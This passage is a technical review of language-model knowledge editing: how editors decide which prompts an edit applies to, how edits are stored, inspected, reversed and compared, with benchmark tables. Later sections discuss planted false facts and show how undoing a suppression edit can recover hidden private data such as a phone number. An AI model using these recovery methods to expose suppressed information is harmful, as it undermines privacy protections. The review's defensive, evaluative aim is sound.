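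The *HoReN* paper proves that repeating the standard form of this step indefinitely would pull every prompt, even an unrelated one, toward the stored keys. The editor therefore takes only one step. After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, it scored 0.93 for generalization and 0.99 for locality. But the step depends on all the keys at once, so a new edit can slightly change how the editor matches prompts to older edits.

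Another option is to compare the prompt with the text of the edit. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) first reject prompts whose distance from the nearest key exceeds a limit based on the typical spacing between stored keys. They then use a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to check whether the prompt and the stored question are about the same entity. They added this check because distance alone cannot separate close prompts about different entities.

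SoftEdit scored 0.94 for generalization and 0.76 for locality when tested on Llama-3.1-8B with commonsense questions that have several plausible answers. GRACE scored 0.21 and 0.96. Even with two checks, SoftEdit changed the answers to about a quarter of the unrelated questions.

SERAC's usual classifier turns the prompt and the edit into separate vectors and compares them. Mitchell and colleagues had already tested a classifier of similar size that reads the two texts together. It reduced the share of out-of-scope fact-checking claims with changed predictions from 24.7% to 7.4%. They suggest that separate vectors may not capture small differences, such as 105,000 deaths versus 111,000. But the more accurate classifier has to read the prompt again with every stored edit, which takes longer as edits accumulate.

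### How INLAY selects and imposes an answer

INLAY, Singh's editor, takes its keys from a sentence encoder, a separate model trained to give paraphrases similar vectors. The keys therefore stay valid if an operator replaces the language model. Singh shortens them with a fixed random projection because retraining a learned one would make the stored keys unusable.

When a prompt arrives, INLAY finds the closest key and applies a gate with three conditions:

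- The prompt must be similar enough to the key.
- The key must beat the runner-up by a set margin.
- The prompt must concern the stored relation and not just the same subject.

The last condition should stop an edit about the Space Needle's location from answering a question about its architect.

If the prompt passes, INLAY raises the score of the stored answer's next token above all others before the model chooses each token. It leaves the other scores unchanged. The model then reliably outputs "Paris", but it cannot use the new fact in its reasoning, because INLAY changes the scores after the reasoning has finished.

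The margin can matter a great deal when many stored edits could match a prompt. In a test with 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, raising the margin from 0 to 0.15 increased locality from 0.57 to 1.00.

### A perfect router with nothing to gain

Singh tested how much a better scope decision could improve INLAY's results, using 1,689 queries based on *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). This benchmark supplies each edit as a clean fact, as a paragraph of text, or as facts extracted from that paragraph. The edits came from CounterFact, MQuAKE-CF (a set of multi-step questions), and real changes recorded in Wikidata.

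Singh ran every action available to INLAY on each query: reciting the stored answer, having the model reason over the retrieved text, and abstaining, which leaves the original model to answer. Singh compared a perfect router, which would pick an action that worked whenever there was one, with a fixed rule that recites the stored answer if possible and otherwise has the model reason over the retrieved text.

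Both scored 78.74%, and they tied in all nine combinations of dataset and format. Abstaining gave the right answer on only 19 queries, and another action also worked on every one of them. This is because every query asks about an edited fact and expects the new answer, so a router can't get credit for recognizing that no edit applies.

A router can even score better on such a test by switching off its own checks. INLAY's gate had lowered accuracy on MQuAKE-CF by up to 15.9 percentage points, so Singh trained a small model to predict when retrieval was reliable. The model raised accuracy by 15.9 points on two of the MQuAKE-CF formats, but the comparison with the fixed rule showed that it had only learned to override a gate that was blocking useful edits. Singh had first taken the gain as evidence that the model made better decisions about individual queries.

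Singh then removed only the matching edit from the store for half the queries, so that no stored edit applied to them. The perfect router now beat the fixed rule by 0.042, or about 71 queries. On 52 queries, abstaining was the only action that worked. Nearly all the gain came from the half with missing edits, where the difference was 0.079, compared with 0.003 in the other half.

Abstaining can succeed only when the original model's answer counts as correct, so the gain of 0.042 depends partly on what that model knows. Deleting an edit is also an artificial way to create an out-of-scope question, as Singh acknowledges. The gain is therefore not an estimate of how much good scope decisions help.

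### How far the finding reaches

Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure scope decisions at all is too broad, because the 1,689 queries leave out the prompts that test locality. Wu and colleagues list the lack of tests on paraphrased and irrelevant facts as a limitation of their benchmark. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts do cover facts that no edit should change, so an editor scores better on them by leaving the original answer alone. INLAY's own locality on these prompts was only 0.82 to 0.83 in three larger models.

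The finding holds for scores based only on questions about edited facts. An editor that applied its nearest stored edit to every prompt, including unrelated ones, could do well on those questions but be useless in practice.

It is also reasonable to treat INLAY's own results with some caution. Singh is an independent researcher and the study's only author. The paper also discloses two weaknesses in how the tests used the gate. First, the main CounterFact and zsRE tests stored only one edit at a time, so the margin check had no runner-up to compare. Second, a bug made the answer-generation code skip the margin and relation checks in a comparison on RippleEdits, a benchmark about the consequences of edits. Fixing the bug changed those scores by no more than 0.003.

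The small change gives little reassurance that the relation check works well. In a separate test, the check only reduced the rate of false activations from 97% to 67%.

### What the usual scores reveal

For an editor that stores edits separately, high generalization is good evidence that it finds the right edit for reworded prompts. Low generalization is harder to interpret, because the editor may have selected no edit, selected the wrong one, or selected the right one and still failed to produce the answer.

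An editor that never activates an edit gets a perfect locality score, so locality means little without generalization. The score also depends heavily on which unrelated prompts are used. The usual zsRE prompts share almost no wording with the edits, so even a crude threshold can reject them.

In *When to Write and When to Suppress*, Zhang and Huang (2026) show how much the choice of router matters by measuring how often different routers correctly left a prompt alone. On CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, a router that looked for the edited subject's name was right 98% of the time, while one based on sentence embeddings was right 49% of the time. For zsRE, they used prompts that keep the edited subject but ask about a different relation. On these prompts, the name-matching router was never right, and the embedding router was right 90% of the time.

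The embedding router had the best overall matching score on CounterFact, so a single combined score would have hidden its main weakness.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, also found that editing methods more often wrongly change answers to questions about a different relation of the edited subject than answers to questions about a neighbouring subject. When they added such same-subject questions to CounterFact, SERAC answered 96.9% of the questions within an edit's scope correctly but preserved only 51.4% of the model's answers to questions outside it. They also checked 128 examples by hand and found that 36.9% of the supposedly out-of-scope CounterFact questions were mislabelled, so some apparent routing errors may be errors in the test.

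A fuller test would combine several types of prompt. The table uses the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris.

| Test prompt | Correct decision | Where similar prompts appear |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded question about its location, with few words in common | Apply the edit | Some paraphrases in CounterFact and zsRE |
| The same wording about another landmark | Apply no edit | CounterFact's neighborhood prompts |
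| A question about its height | Apply no edit | Tests by Chen and colleagues and by Zhang and Huang |
| Its location, with this edit removed and others still stored | Apply no edit | Singh's test with missing edits |
| Its architect, when a second edit has changed that too | Apply the second edit | Rare in CounterFact and zsRE |

All the edits would need to be stored at the same time, so that the editor has to choose among them for each prompt. The test should also record which edit the editor selected, because the wrong edit can still produce the right answer, as when two edits both have the answer "Paris".

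## Finding and removing one edit

Someone will sometimes need to withdraw an edit, even if the editor picks the right edit for every prompt. The operator then has to find that edit in the store, remove it, and check how the model behaves without it. How hard the edit is to find depends on what the store contains.

### What an inspector can read in each store

SERAC keeps its edits as text, so an inspector can search them for "Space Needle". Most stores are harder to read. In Singh's editor INLAY, each row holds the tokens of the answer, some metadata, and a key from a sentence encoder. An inspector can read the answer "Paris" from the tokens, but the key is a list of numbers that doesn't reveal the question. Unless the metadata name the subject, the inspector can't tell which question the edit answers.

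A GRACE entry is about as informative, since it contains only a label giving the new answer, two activation vectors and a radius. Someone who suspects a particular edit can run the question through the model and check whether the question's activation falls inside an entry's radius. This can confirm a suspicion, but it cannot produce a list of edited facts, because nobody can try every possible question.

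SoLA's table shows how many adapters there are and which keys lead to each one, but the only way to see what an adapter contains is to run the model on a prompt with that adapter switched on. In WISE, subtracting the original matrix from the edited copy gives the sum of hundreds of edits. With ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, finding even that sum requires a saved copy of the original weights.

| Store | What an inspector can read directly | What takes test prompts or a second copy of the weights |
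|---|---|---|
| Text records (SERAC) | The whole edit | Which prompts it applies to |
| Rows (INLAY) | The new answer and any metadata | The subject and relation, unless the metadata name them |
| Codebook (GRACE) | The new answer and the radius | The subject and relation |
| Adapters (SoLA) | The number of adapters and keys | What each adapter changes |
| Side memory (WISE) | Nothing about single edits | The combined effect of all edits |
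| Edited matrix (AlphaEdit) | Nothing | The sum of all edits |

The n-gram tables that EngramEdit changes are easier to inspect than an ordinary matrix, because each embedding is used for particular n-grams. Someone with the original table could find the changed embeddings and learn that an edit involved "of Alex", but not whether it changed Alex's employer or mother tongue.

### Why an operator still needs a log

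GRACE merges many edits into shared entries, and MELO deletes some keys without removing the training behind them, so the stored entries don't correspond one-to-one with the edits. The methods, as described in their papers, also don't require a record of who made an edit, when, or on what evidence.

A useful log would record the prompt and its rewordings, the old and new answers, the date, the reason, and the number of the resulting entry or adapter. The operator could then trace a wrong output to the entry the editor selected, and from there to the request that created it. The operator could also check the store against the log, since any entry with no matching line deserves a closer look.

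Exact removal often depends on the log too, whether the operator is rebuilding a GRACE codebook or subtracting an edit from a shared matrix.

But someone who plants a false fact in a model will not log it, and a model from a public repository may come without a log. An inspector then has only the weights to examine.

### What the weights alone reveal

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tested how much an inspector could learn from an edited matrix. Their method, EditScope, trains the model to output the object that an edit introduced. Each training example uses the same five meaningless tokens as input but a different edited matrix. Training adjusts only the other weights in that matrix's layer. If the edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the correct output is "Paris".

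They trained the decoder on 600 matrices, each with a single CounterFact edit, and tested it on matrices with other edits. The table shows how often it identified the right object. For ROME, they trained the decoder in the edited layer. For the other two editors, which change several layers, they trained it in the layer before the edited ones.

| Editor | Model | Relations seen in training | New relations |
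|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | LLaMA-3-8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Youssef and colleagues think EditScope works because editors like ROME overfit, making the new object so likely that it stands out in the weights. AlphaEdit's changes are less pronounced, and EditScope almost never recovered them.

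The object alone also doesn't identify the edit, since "Paris" could be the new location of any landmark. A separate classifier, choosing among 30 relations, identified the correct one for 64.9% of ROME edits to GPT2-XL and 26.6% of those to LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 3.6% for the random baseline. Neither method identifies the subject.

These tests also gave the inspector two advantages. Each matrix contained only one edit, whereas a real one might contain thousands. The training matrices also came from editing the original model, although the task assumes that the inspector does not have the original matrix. An inspector who could make them could instead compare the edited matrix with the original.

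Comparing two versions of a model can also reveal which subjects were edited, as Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. The updates made by ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit depend on the keys of the edited facts, and those keys depend mostly on the subject. Given a list of candidate subjects that included the right ones, Sun and colleagues identified nearly all the subjects of CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, along with prompts close in meaning to those used for editing.

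An operator who keeps both versions could use the same property to check that a release changed only the subjects in its log. But because of this property, publishing both versions can disclose what the edits were about. Sun and colleagues propose adding decoys to each update to obscure the fingerprint.

### Deleting an edit from a separate store

With a separate store, removing an edit usually means deleting an entry, but the published tests of this are limited.

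Luo and colleagues tested SoLA on five zsRE questions. They edited the model's answers to all five, deleted the keys for four of the edits, and asked the questions again. The model went back to its original answers on those four, including the meaningless answer "Positioning", and kept its edited answer on the fifth. For example, the original model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra. The edit changed the answer to Cancer, and deleting the key changed it back to Hydra.

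Four deletions are too few to show much about reliability. A method that failed half the time would still succeed all four times in about one in 16 such tests. The test also used only the exact prompts from editing and no rewordings, which might still match another key for the same fact. It could detect damage to only one other edit.

Luo and colleagues' claim that SoLA is the first method in the literature to achieve reversible editing is too strong. GRACE had a detachable codebook in 2022, and deleting a single GRACE entry is exact as long as the codebook has only ever added entries. An operator can also delete the neurons that T-Patcher added for one edit. SoLA's advance is that later edits never change an existing key or adapter, so an operator can delete a task without checking whether later edits have changed it.

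Removing a whole task from SoLA should also be exact, because no adapter or key depends on the other tasks. Apart from randomness in training, the remaining store should be the same as if the deleted task had never been added. The five-question test did not check this, because it compared answers with the original model's instead of rerunning the stream of edits without the deleted ones.

Singh argues convincingly that INLAY's deletion is exact by construction. No row depends on any other, so after a deletion the table is identical to one that never contained the row. This holds even though rows can interfere in the scope decision. If the deleted row had been blocking a similar edit by narrowing its margin, that edit applies again, as it would if the row had never existed.

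A user who asks about the deleted fact could still get the wrong answer, because INLAY might select another row with a similar key. Singh's test with missing edits came close to measuring this, but its main result shows which of INLAY's possible actions would have given the right answer, not how often the gate would have abstained.

*Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion on sets of facts. Its system keeps facts in separate memory units, each with its own key, and the similarity between a prompt and the keys determines each unit's weight. Despite the name, it does not use DeepSeek's Engram tables. The facts came from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, so the model could not have known them beforehand. The table shows the share of facts the model recalled.

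| Facts | Before storing | After storing | After deleting the first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to be deleted | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Set to be kept | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

This is better evidence of isolation than SoLA's test, because it checks a whole set of retained facts. But recall counts only right answers, so it can miss other changes. The weights of the units always sum to 1, so deleting a unit with a weight of 0.1 raises a neighbour's weight from 0.9 to 1, which slightly changes the neighbour's output even if the answer stays the same. A question about a deleted fact also has to use the remaining units. If one of them supplied another author's details, recall would still be 0.01, the same as if the model had returned to its original answer.

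Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit more thoroughly in one respect, by also switching off the same number of unrelated updates as a control. But they too measured only whether prompts about the edited facts stopped favouring the new answer.

None of these experiments tested whether removal was exact. The SoLA experiments checked only edited prompts, and the Engram Injection experiments checked recall of deleted and retained facts. INLAY's removal is exact by design.

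A direct test would run the same stream of edits on two copies of a model, leaving one edit out of the second copy. It would then delete that edit from the first copy and compare the two copies' output probabilities on rewordings, neighbouring facts and unrelated text. The probabilities should be the same with INLAY but would often differ with GRACE, because the radii GRACE shrinks for an edit stay small after the edit is deleted.

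### Undoing every edit in a matrix

An operator who has the original weights can reload them and repeat the edits worth keeping. Without the original weights or a log of the edits, the operator can only use edit reversal, which tries to undo edits from the edited model alone.

Youssef and colleagues do this with singular value decomposition, the technique that LadderEdit uses to shorten adapters. They split the whole edited matrix into rank-one components, ordered by size. A ROME update is also a rank-one matrix, and often a large one. In GPT2-XL, it closely matched the largest component of the edited matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In LLaMA-3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the largest components.

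Reversal removes the largest components and keeps the rest. Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 single edits made with ROME. They counted how often the model's next token matched the original model's, and how often it was still the edited token.

| Model | Original token after removing one component | Components removed for best result | Original token | Edited token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
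| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 5.5% | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the new answer is easier than restoring the old one. After the edit was reversed, LLaMA-3-8B still gave the edited answer on 6.5% of prompts, and on another 13.5% it gave neither the edited nor the original answer. Some of these other answers were close to the original. For a prompt about the athlete Tim Tebow, the original model continued with "for the New York Mets" and the reversed model with "for the New York Jets".

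AlphaEdit's changes are again harder to find. The best results for single edits were 81% on GPT2-XL and 64% on LLaMA-3-8B. The LLaMA-3-8B result required removing 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues found no loss of general ability after reversal, but they checked this with ROME edits and removed only 15 components.

The method can also reverse many edits at once. After a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, it restored the original answer for 59% of them on GPT-J, 67% on Mistral-7B and 47% on Qwen2.5-7B. But it reverses useful edits along with harmful ones, so an operator who uses it to remove a planted falsehood will also lose many of the legitimate corrections.

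### Reversing only selected edits

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to avoid that loss. It starts from the same decomposition but shrinks selected entries within the largest components instead of deleting the components. Each component is a product of two vectors, u and v. The method gives every entry of both vectors a gate between 0 and 1, and the closer the gate is to 0, the more the entry shrinks. It then scales each vector back to its original length.

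Suppose v is (0.8, 0.6), and the edit to be reversed depends mainly on the second entry. Gates of 1 and 0 turn v into (0.8, 0), and rescaling gives (1, 0). A key along the second axis no longer activates the component, but a key along the first axis activates it somewhat more strongly, so edits that depend on the first entry may also change a little.

The method trains the gates on rewordings of the selected facts. The original model is not available as a target, so the method uses a reference model, which is the edited model with all its largest components removed. The gated model learns to match the reference model's next-token probabilities on the selected facts. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the subject's last one.

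The main experiments made 100 edits and then reversed either one or 50 of them. For reversed facts, agreement is the share of prompts on which the most likely next token matches the original model's. For the remaining edits, it is the share on which that token still matches the edited model's. The baseline, re-editing, uses AlphaEdit to edit the selected facts back toward the reference model's answers. The table gives agreement for LLaMA-2-7B, with re-editing first and gated shrinkage second.

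| Original edits | Facts reversed | Agreement on reversed facts (%) | Agreement on remaining edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 1 | 89 / 86 | 98 / 93 |
| ROME, CounterFact | 50 | 87 / 86 | 83 / 75 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 1 | 52 / 61 | 98 / 82 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 50 | 54 / 59 | 80 / 55 |
| ROME, zsRE | 1 | 100 / 99 | 98 / 92 |
| ROME, zsRE | 50 | 100 / 99 | 48 / 76 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 1 | 99 / 99 | 96 / 93 |
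| MEMIT, zsRE | 50 | 99 / 99 | 53 / 63 |

Reversing 50 facts instead of one hardly changes the result for the reversed facts, but it does much more damage to the edits that should stay. When reversing one fact, re-editing preserves those edits better than gated shrinkage in every row. When reversing 50, re-editing preserves more of them on CounterFact, but gated shrinkage does better on zsRE.

Edits spread over several layers are harder to reverse selectively. On CounterFact, agreement on reversed facts is 86% for ROME, which changes one layer, and about 60% for MEMIT, which changes several. Much of that gap comes from the reference model, which agreed with the original on only 60% of the MEMIT prompts. The gates imitate the reference model, so they are unlikely to do better.

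Most of these scores also come from the rewordings used to train the gates. After 50 reversals of ROME edits to LLaMA-3-8B on CounterFact, agreement was 76% on those rewordings but 46% on the prompts originally used for editing. On GPT2-XL, the figures were 96% and 59%. Many edits that seem to have been removed are therefore still partly in place.

The problem grows with the number of edits. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to LLaMA-3-8B on CounterFact, reversing 50 of them by gated shrinkage gave 55% agreement on the reversed facts and 44% on the rest, while re-editing gave 62% and 56%. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to the same model, re-editing kept all the remaining edits but restored none of the selected facts, while gated shrinkage scored about 30% on both.

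The method also needs a list of the subjects and relations to reverse. Its designers assume a separate detector will supply this list, and did not test what happens when the detector is wrong. A log of the edits would supply it more reliably. If the log also held the keys and residuals, the operator could subtract the edits from the matrix without estimating where they lie.

### Why the old answer comes back

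When an edit is kept in a store beside a frozen model, removing it brings back the original answer because the edit never changed the weights that produce that answer. ROME and MEMIT do change those weights, so in their case the return of the old answer needs an explanation.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that these editors suppress the original fact without erasing it. For example, an edit might change a model's answer about what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. To test the idea, they trained a mask to undo any edit by setting the weights at a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix to zero. Training rewarded masks that made the original object more likely than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's other output close to the original.

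They trained a separate mask for each combination of model and editor. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 single CounterFact edits covering ten relations and tested it on 1,700 other edits with the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained the mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 different edits. The table shows results for the test edits. Before masking, the edited models preferred the original object in at most 7.2% of cases.

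| Editor and model | Weights removed | Prefers the original object | Same top token as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask contains no information about the facts in the test, so the answers must come from what is left of the model. However, training and testing used the same ten relations, so the mask may have learned to favour typical answers for them, which would account for some of the successes.

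Holmov and colleagues also traced how the edited answer overrides the original. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. Later attention layers then amplified this signal, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the excess attention and left those feed-forward layers mostly unaffected.

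This fits how ROME works, since it replaces the output of only one layer for the edited key. Every other layer keeps its original weights, and a model can retrieve a fact through more than one of them.

In a further test, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the editor needs the masked weights to succeed. This overstates the result, since more than a third of the edits still worked without them. They also did not test AlphaEdit.

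### Edits meant to suppress information

When an ordinary correction is removed, the return of the old answer shows that the removal worked. But if the edit was meant to hide that answer, removing it can expose the information. For example, if a model has memorized a private phone number and the operator adds an edit that makes it answer "not available", anyone who removes that edit may get the number back.

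Removing an edit stored in a codebook, a set of rows or an adapter takes no skill. The frozen weights still contain the information the edit was meant to hide, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the store. These designs can therefore hide information only from users who have to go through the operator's system.

Writing the edit into the weights makes recovery harder but does not rule it out. Removing the largest components requires no knowledge of the edit, and the mask worked on edits outside its training set. An edit can also make the information it was meant to hide easier to find. Sun and colleagues warn that the difference between two published versions of a model can point to the person whose details the operator tried to hide, and that finding such information among billions of weights would otherwise be impractical.

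It is uncertain how often this would succeed with private data. The reversal experiments used well-known facts about cities, athletes and companies, which probably appeared many times in the training data. A phone number that appeared only once or twice may be stored less redundantly, and an edit might damage it more.

The log also needs protection. Recording the old answer beside the new one is useful for a correction, but doing so for the phone number would create another copy of the information the operator wanted to remove.

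## Generalization, storage and speed compared

An operator choosing an editor must also consider how well its edits carry over to other questions, how much space they take and how much they slow the model. Yu and colleagues compared LadderEdit with most of the designs covered so far, on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their reference was per-edit LoRA, which keeps a full rank-8 adapter for every edit. The table gives reliability, generalization and locality after 2,000 zsRE edits, and after 50,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a benchmark for very long streams. All scores are averages over three random seeds.

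| Editor | LLaMA-3-8B, zsRE | Mistral-7B, zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B, WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.34 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.01 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.55 / 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.43 / 0.99 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.73 |
| MELO | 0.55 / 0.49 / 0.89 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.87 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.85 |
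| AlphaEdit | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.60 / 0.71 |
| Per-edit LoRA | 0.94 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.89 / 1.00 | Not reported |
| LadderEdit | 0.94 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.84 / 0.98 |

The paper prints a locality of 0.00 for MEMOIR on Mistral-7B, but the average it reports for the three measures implies 0.81, so the table uses 0.81.

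Per-edit LoRA and LadderEdit are the only methods that do well on all three measures, but their lead is much smaller on CounterFact. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B, per-edit LoRA had a reliability of 0.71, compared with 0.66 for MEMOIR and 0.62 for GRACE. GRACE had slightly better locality. Yu and colleagues do not report generalization on that benchmark.

Differences of a few hundredths mean little here, because LadderEdit's average on LLaMA-3-8B after 2,000 zsRE edits is 0.94, 0.95 or 0.91 in different tables of the same paper.

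### The adapters came already chosen

The main caveat is that Yu and colleagues supplied per-edit LoRA and LadderEdit with the adapter for the edit being tested on every question. GRACE, WISE, MEMOIR and MELO used their own lookups, so only their scores include routing errors.

The locality scores also need careful interpretation, because the test ran each unrelated question with the adapter for its paired edit on, when it should have been off. A locality of 1.00 therefore shows that an adapter trained on one fact hardly changes the answer to an unrelated question. The test didn't measure whether a working system would correctly leave the adapter off.

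In a smaller test with 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, Yu and colleagues made the system search for the adapter. With a retriever trained on edit prompts, LadderEdit's generalization fell from 0.91 to 0.86 and its average from 0.95 to 0.92. With an off-the-shelf sentence encoder, the two scores were 0.81 and 0.88. Yu and colleagues did not repeat this test with 2,000 or 50,000 edits, where the system would have to choose among more similar edits for each question.

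Routing lowers WISE's scores by a comparable amount. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, WISE's lookup lowered its average on the three measures by 0.09 after 3,000 edits. Losses of this size would narrow the adapters' lead over WISE on zsRE but probably not remove it.

A poor lookup could reduce reliability more. Yu and colleagues list the same storage for MELO as for per-edit LoRA, so they seem to have given every edit a full adapter instead of using MELO's usual shared blocks. Even so, MELO's reliability on LLaMA-3-8B was only 0.55, compared with 0.94 for per-edit LoRA with the adapter already chosen. Differences in training may account for part of that gap.

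If every edit has its own adapter and the system always receives the right one, reliability should not depend on the number of edits. But per-edit LoRA's reliability on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 1.00 after 100 edits to 0.77 after 2,000. Later edits may have been harder, but that can't explain why reliability on LLaMA-3-8B rose from 0.85 after 500 edits to 0.95 after 1,000. Even if all of the next 500 edits had succeeded, it would have reached only 0.925, so either the two runs used different edits or one of the figures is wrong.

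### Why papers disagree about the same editor

ROME scores 0.99 for reliability on Qwen2.5-7B in Singh's table of 2,000 zsRE edits, and 0.00 in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. The scores differ because Singh restored the original weights after testing each edit, while Yu and colleagues left all 2,000 edits in place.

Some disagreements are harder to trace because Yu and colleagues seem to have taken part of their results from earlier papers. On Mistral-7B, their scores for fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE after 100 and 1,000 edits match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimals in all 30 cases. New runs with three seeds would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly.

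The scores for GRACE and WISE on LLaMA-3-8B after 1,000 edits also match those in the MEMOIR paper, but the scores for MEMOIR don't. Its reliability, for example, is 0.94 in the MEMOIR paper and 0.77 in Yu and colleagues' table. MEMOIR's scores after 15,000 edits in the original paper are even better than its scores after 2,000 edits in the table. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so MEMOIR may be stronger than it appears in their table.

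**AlphaEdit.** Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit on LLaMA-3-8B and measured a reliability of 0.945 after 2,000 zsRE edits, compared with 0.62 in the table above. They made their edits in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 20 times. Yu and colleagues do not give a batch size for AlphaEdit. If they made the edits one at a time, the weights changed 2,000 times.

This explanation is plausible, because AlphaEdit also did worse on versions of this model in the LOKI and BetaEdit tests, which made edits one at a time. But batch size can't fully explain the results. Singh measured only 0.63 for AlphaEdit on GPT-J with each edit tested alone, while Suresh and Hariharan measured 99.6% after 2,000 edits. Edits couldn't accumulate in Singh's test, so some other setting must have lowered the score.

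The results on WikiBigEdit also suggest that settings matter. AlphaEdit did better on Qwen2.5-7B after 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits than after 2,000 zsRE edits, even though 25 times as many edits should do more damage to shared weights. The benchmarks differ, and the batch size or another setting may also have changed.

The two locality figures for AlphaEdit measure different things. Suresh and Hariharan report accuracy on unrelated questions, which editing barely changed. Yu and colleagues report the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same after editing, so their 0.21 means about four out of five changed.

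**GRACE.** GRACE's generalization score on zsRE is 0.34 on LLaMA-3-8B in the table above, but only 0.01 to 0.06 in the *HoReN* paper. Suresh and Hariharan found that the unedited LLaMA-3-8B already scores 36.3% on reworded zsRE questions, apparently because the measure gives credit for partly correct answers. An editor whose edits never applied to a rewording would score about the same, so the 0.34 doesn't mean that GRACE corrected a third of the rewordings. The same behaviour would score near zero on a stricter measure, which may explain the *HoReN* figures.

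*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence because it includes the unedited model's score on the same test. The test used 1,000 Wikidata records of facts that change over time, such as who leads a city. Each record required two edits, one for a date after the change and one for a date before it. An answer counted as correct if the generated text contained the right name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LLaMA-3-8B.

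| Question | Unedited model | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt, later date | 9.5 | 95.1 | 9.0 |
| Edited prompt, earlier date | 15.7 | 96.8 | 15.5 |
| Reworded, later date | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Reworded, earlier date | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| No date | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.9 |

GRACE learned only the exact prompts, and its score equaled the unedited model's on every other type of question. WISE scored close to the unedited model even on the edited prompts, so its side memory seems to have had almost no effect.

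GRACE can also do worse on rewordings than a model with no edits. In zsRE tests by Wang and colleagues, the unedited LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.36. GRACE's generalization score was also 0.36 after one edit, but it fell to 0.08 after 1,000. They attribute the drop to shrinking radii, but a rewording outside every radius gets the unedited model's answer, which should keep the score near 0.36. More likely, some rewordings land inside another edit's radius and get the wrong value. Many zsRE questions share a template, so this could happen often without affecting the unrelated search queries used to test locality.

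Singh's result for GRACE probably comes from a faulty run, because GRACE on GPT-J scored only 0.01 on the edited zsRE prompts themselves, while the unedited model scored 0.22.

### Consequences of an edited fact

Generalization scores cover only rewordings of the edited question. RippleEdits also tests what follows from the edit. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should place it in France (propagation) but still name the same architect (preservation).

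Singh tested 100 RippleEdits edits on two models, using the same subjects for every method and checking that each edit had been applied. As a baseline, Singh put the new fact in the prompt of the unedited model. Each cell gives the overall score, then propagation and preservation. The overall scores match a weighting that counts propagation twice as much as preservation.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
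|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 0.396 / 0.457 / 0.276 | 0.438 / 0.453 / 0.408 |
| WISE | 0.343 / 0.477 / 0.073 | 0.142 / 0.051 / 0.325 |
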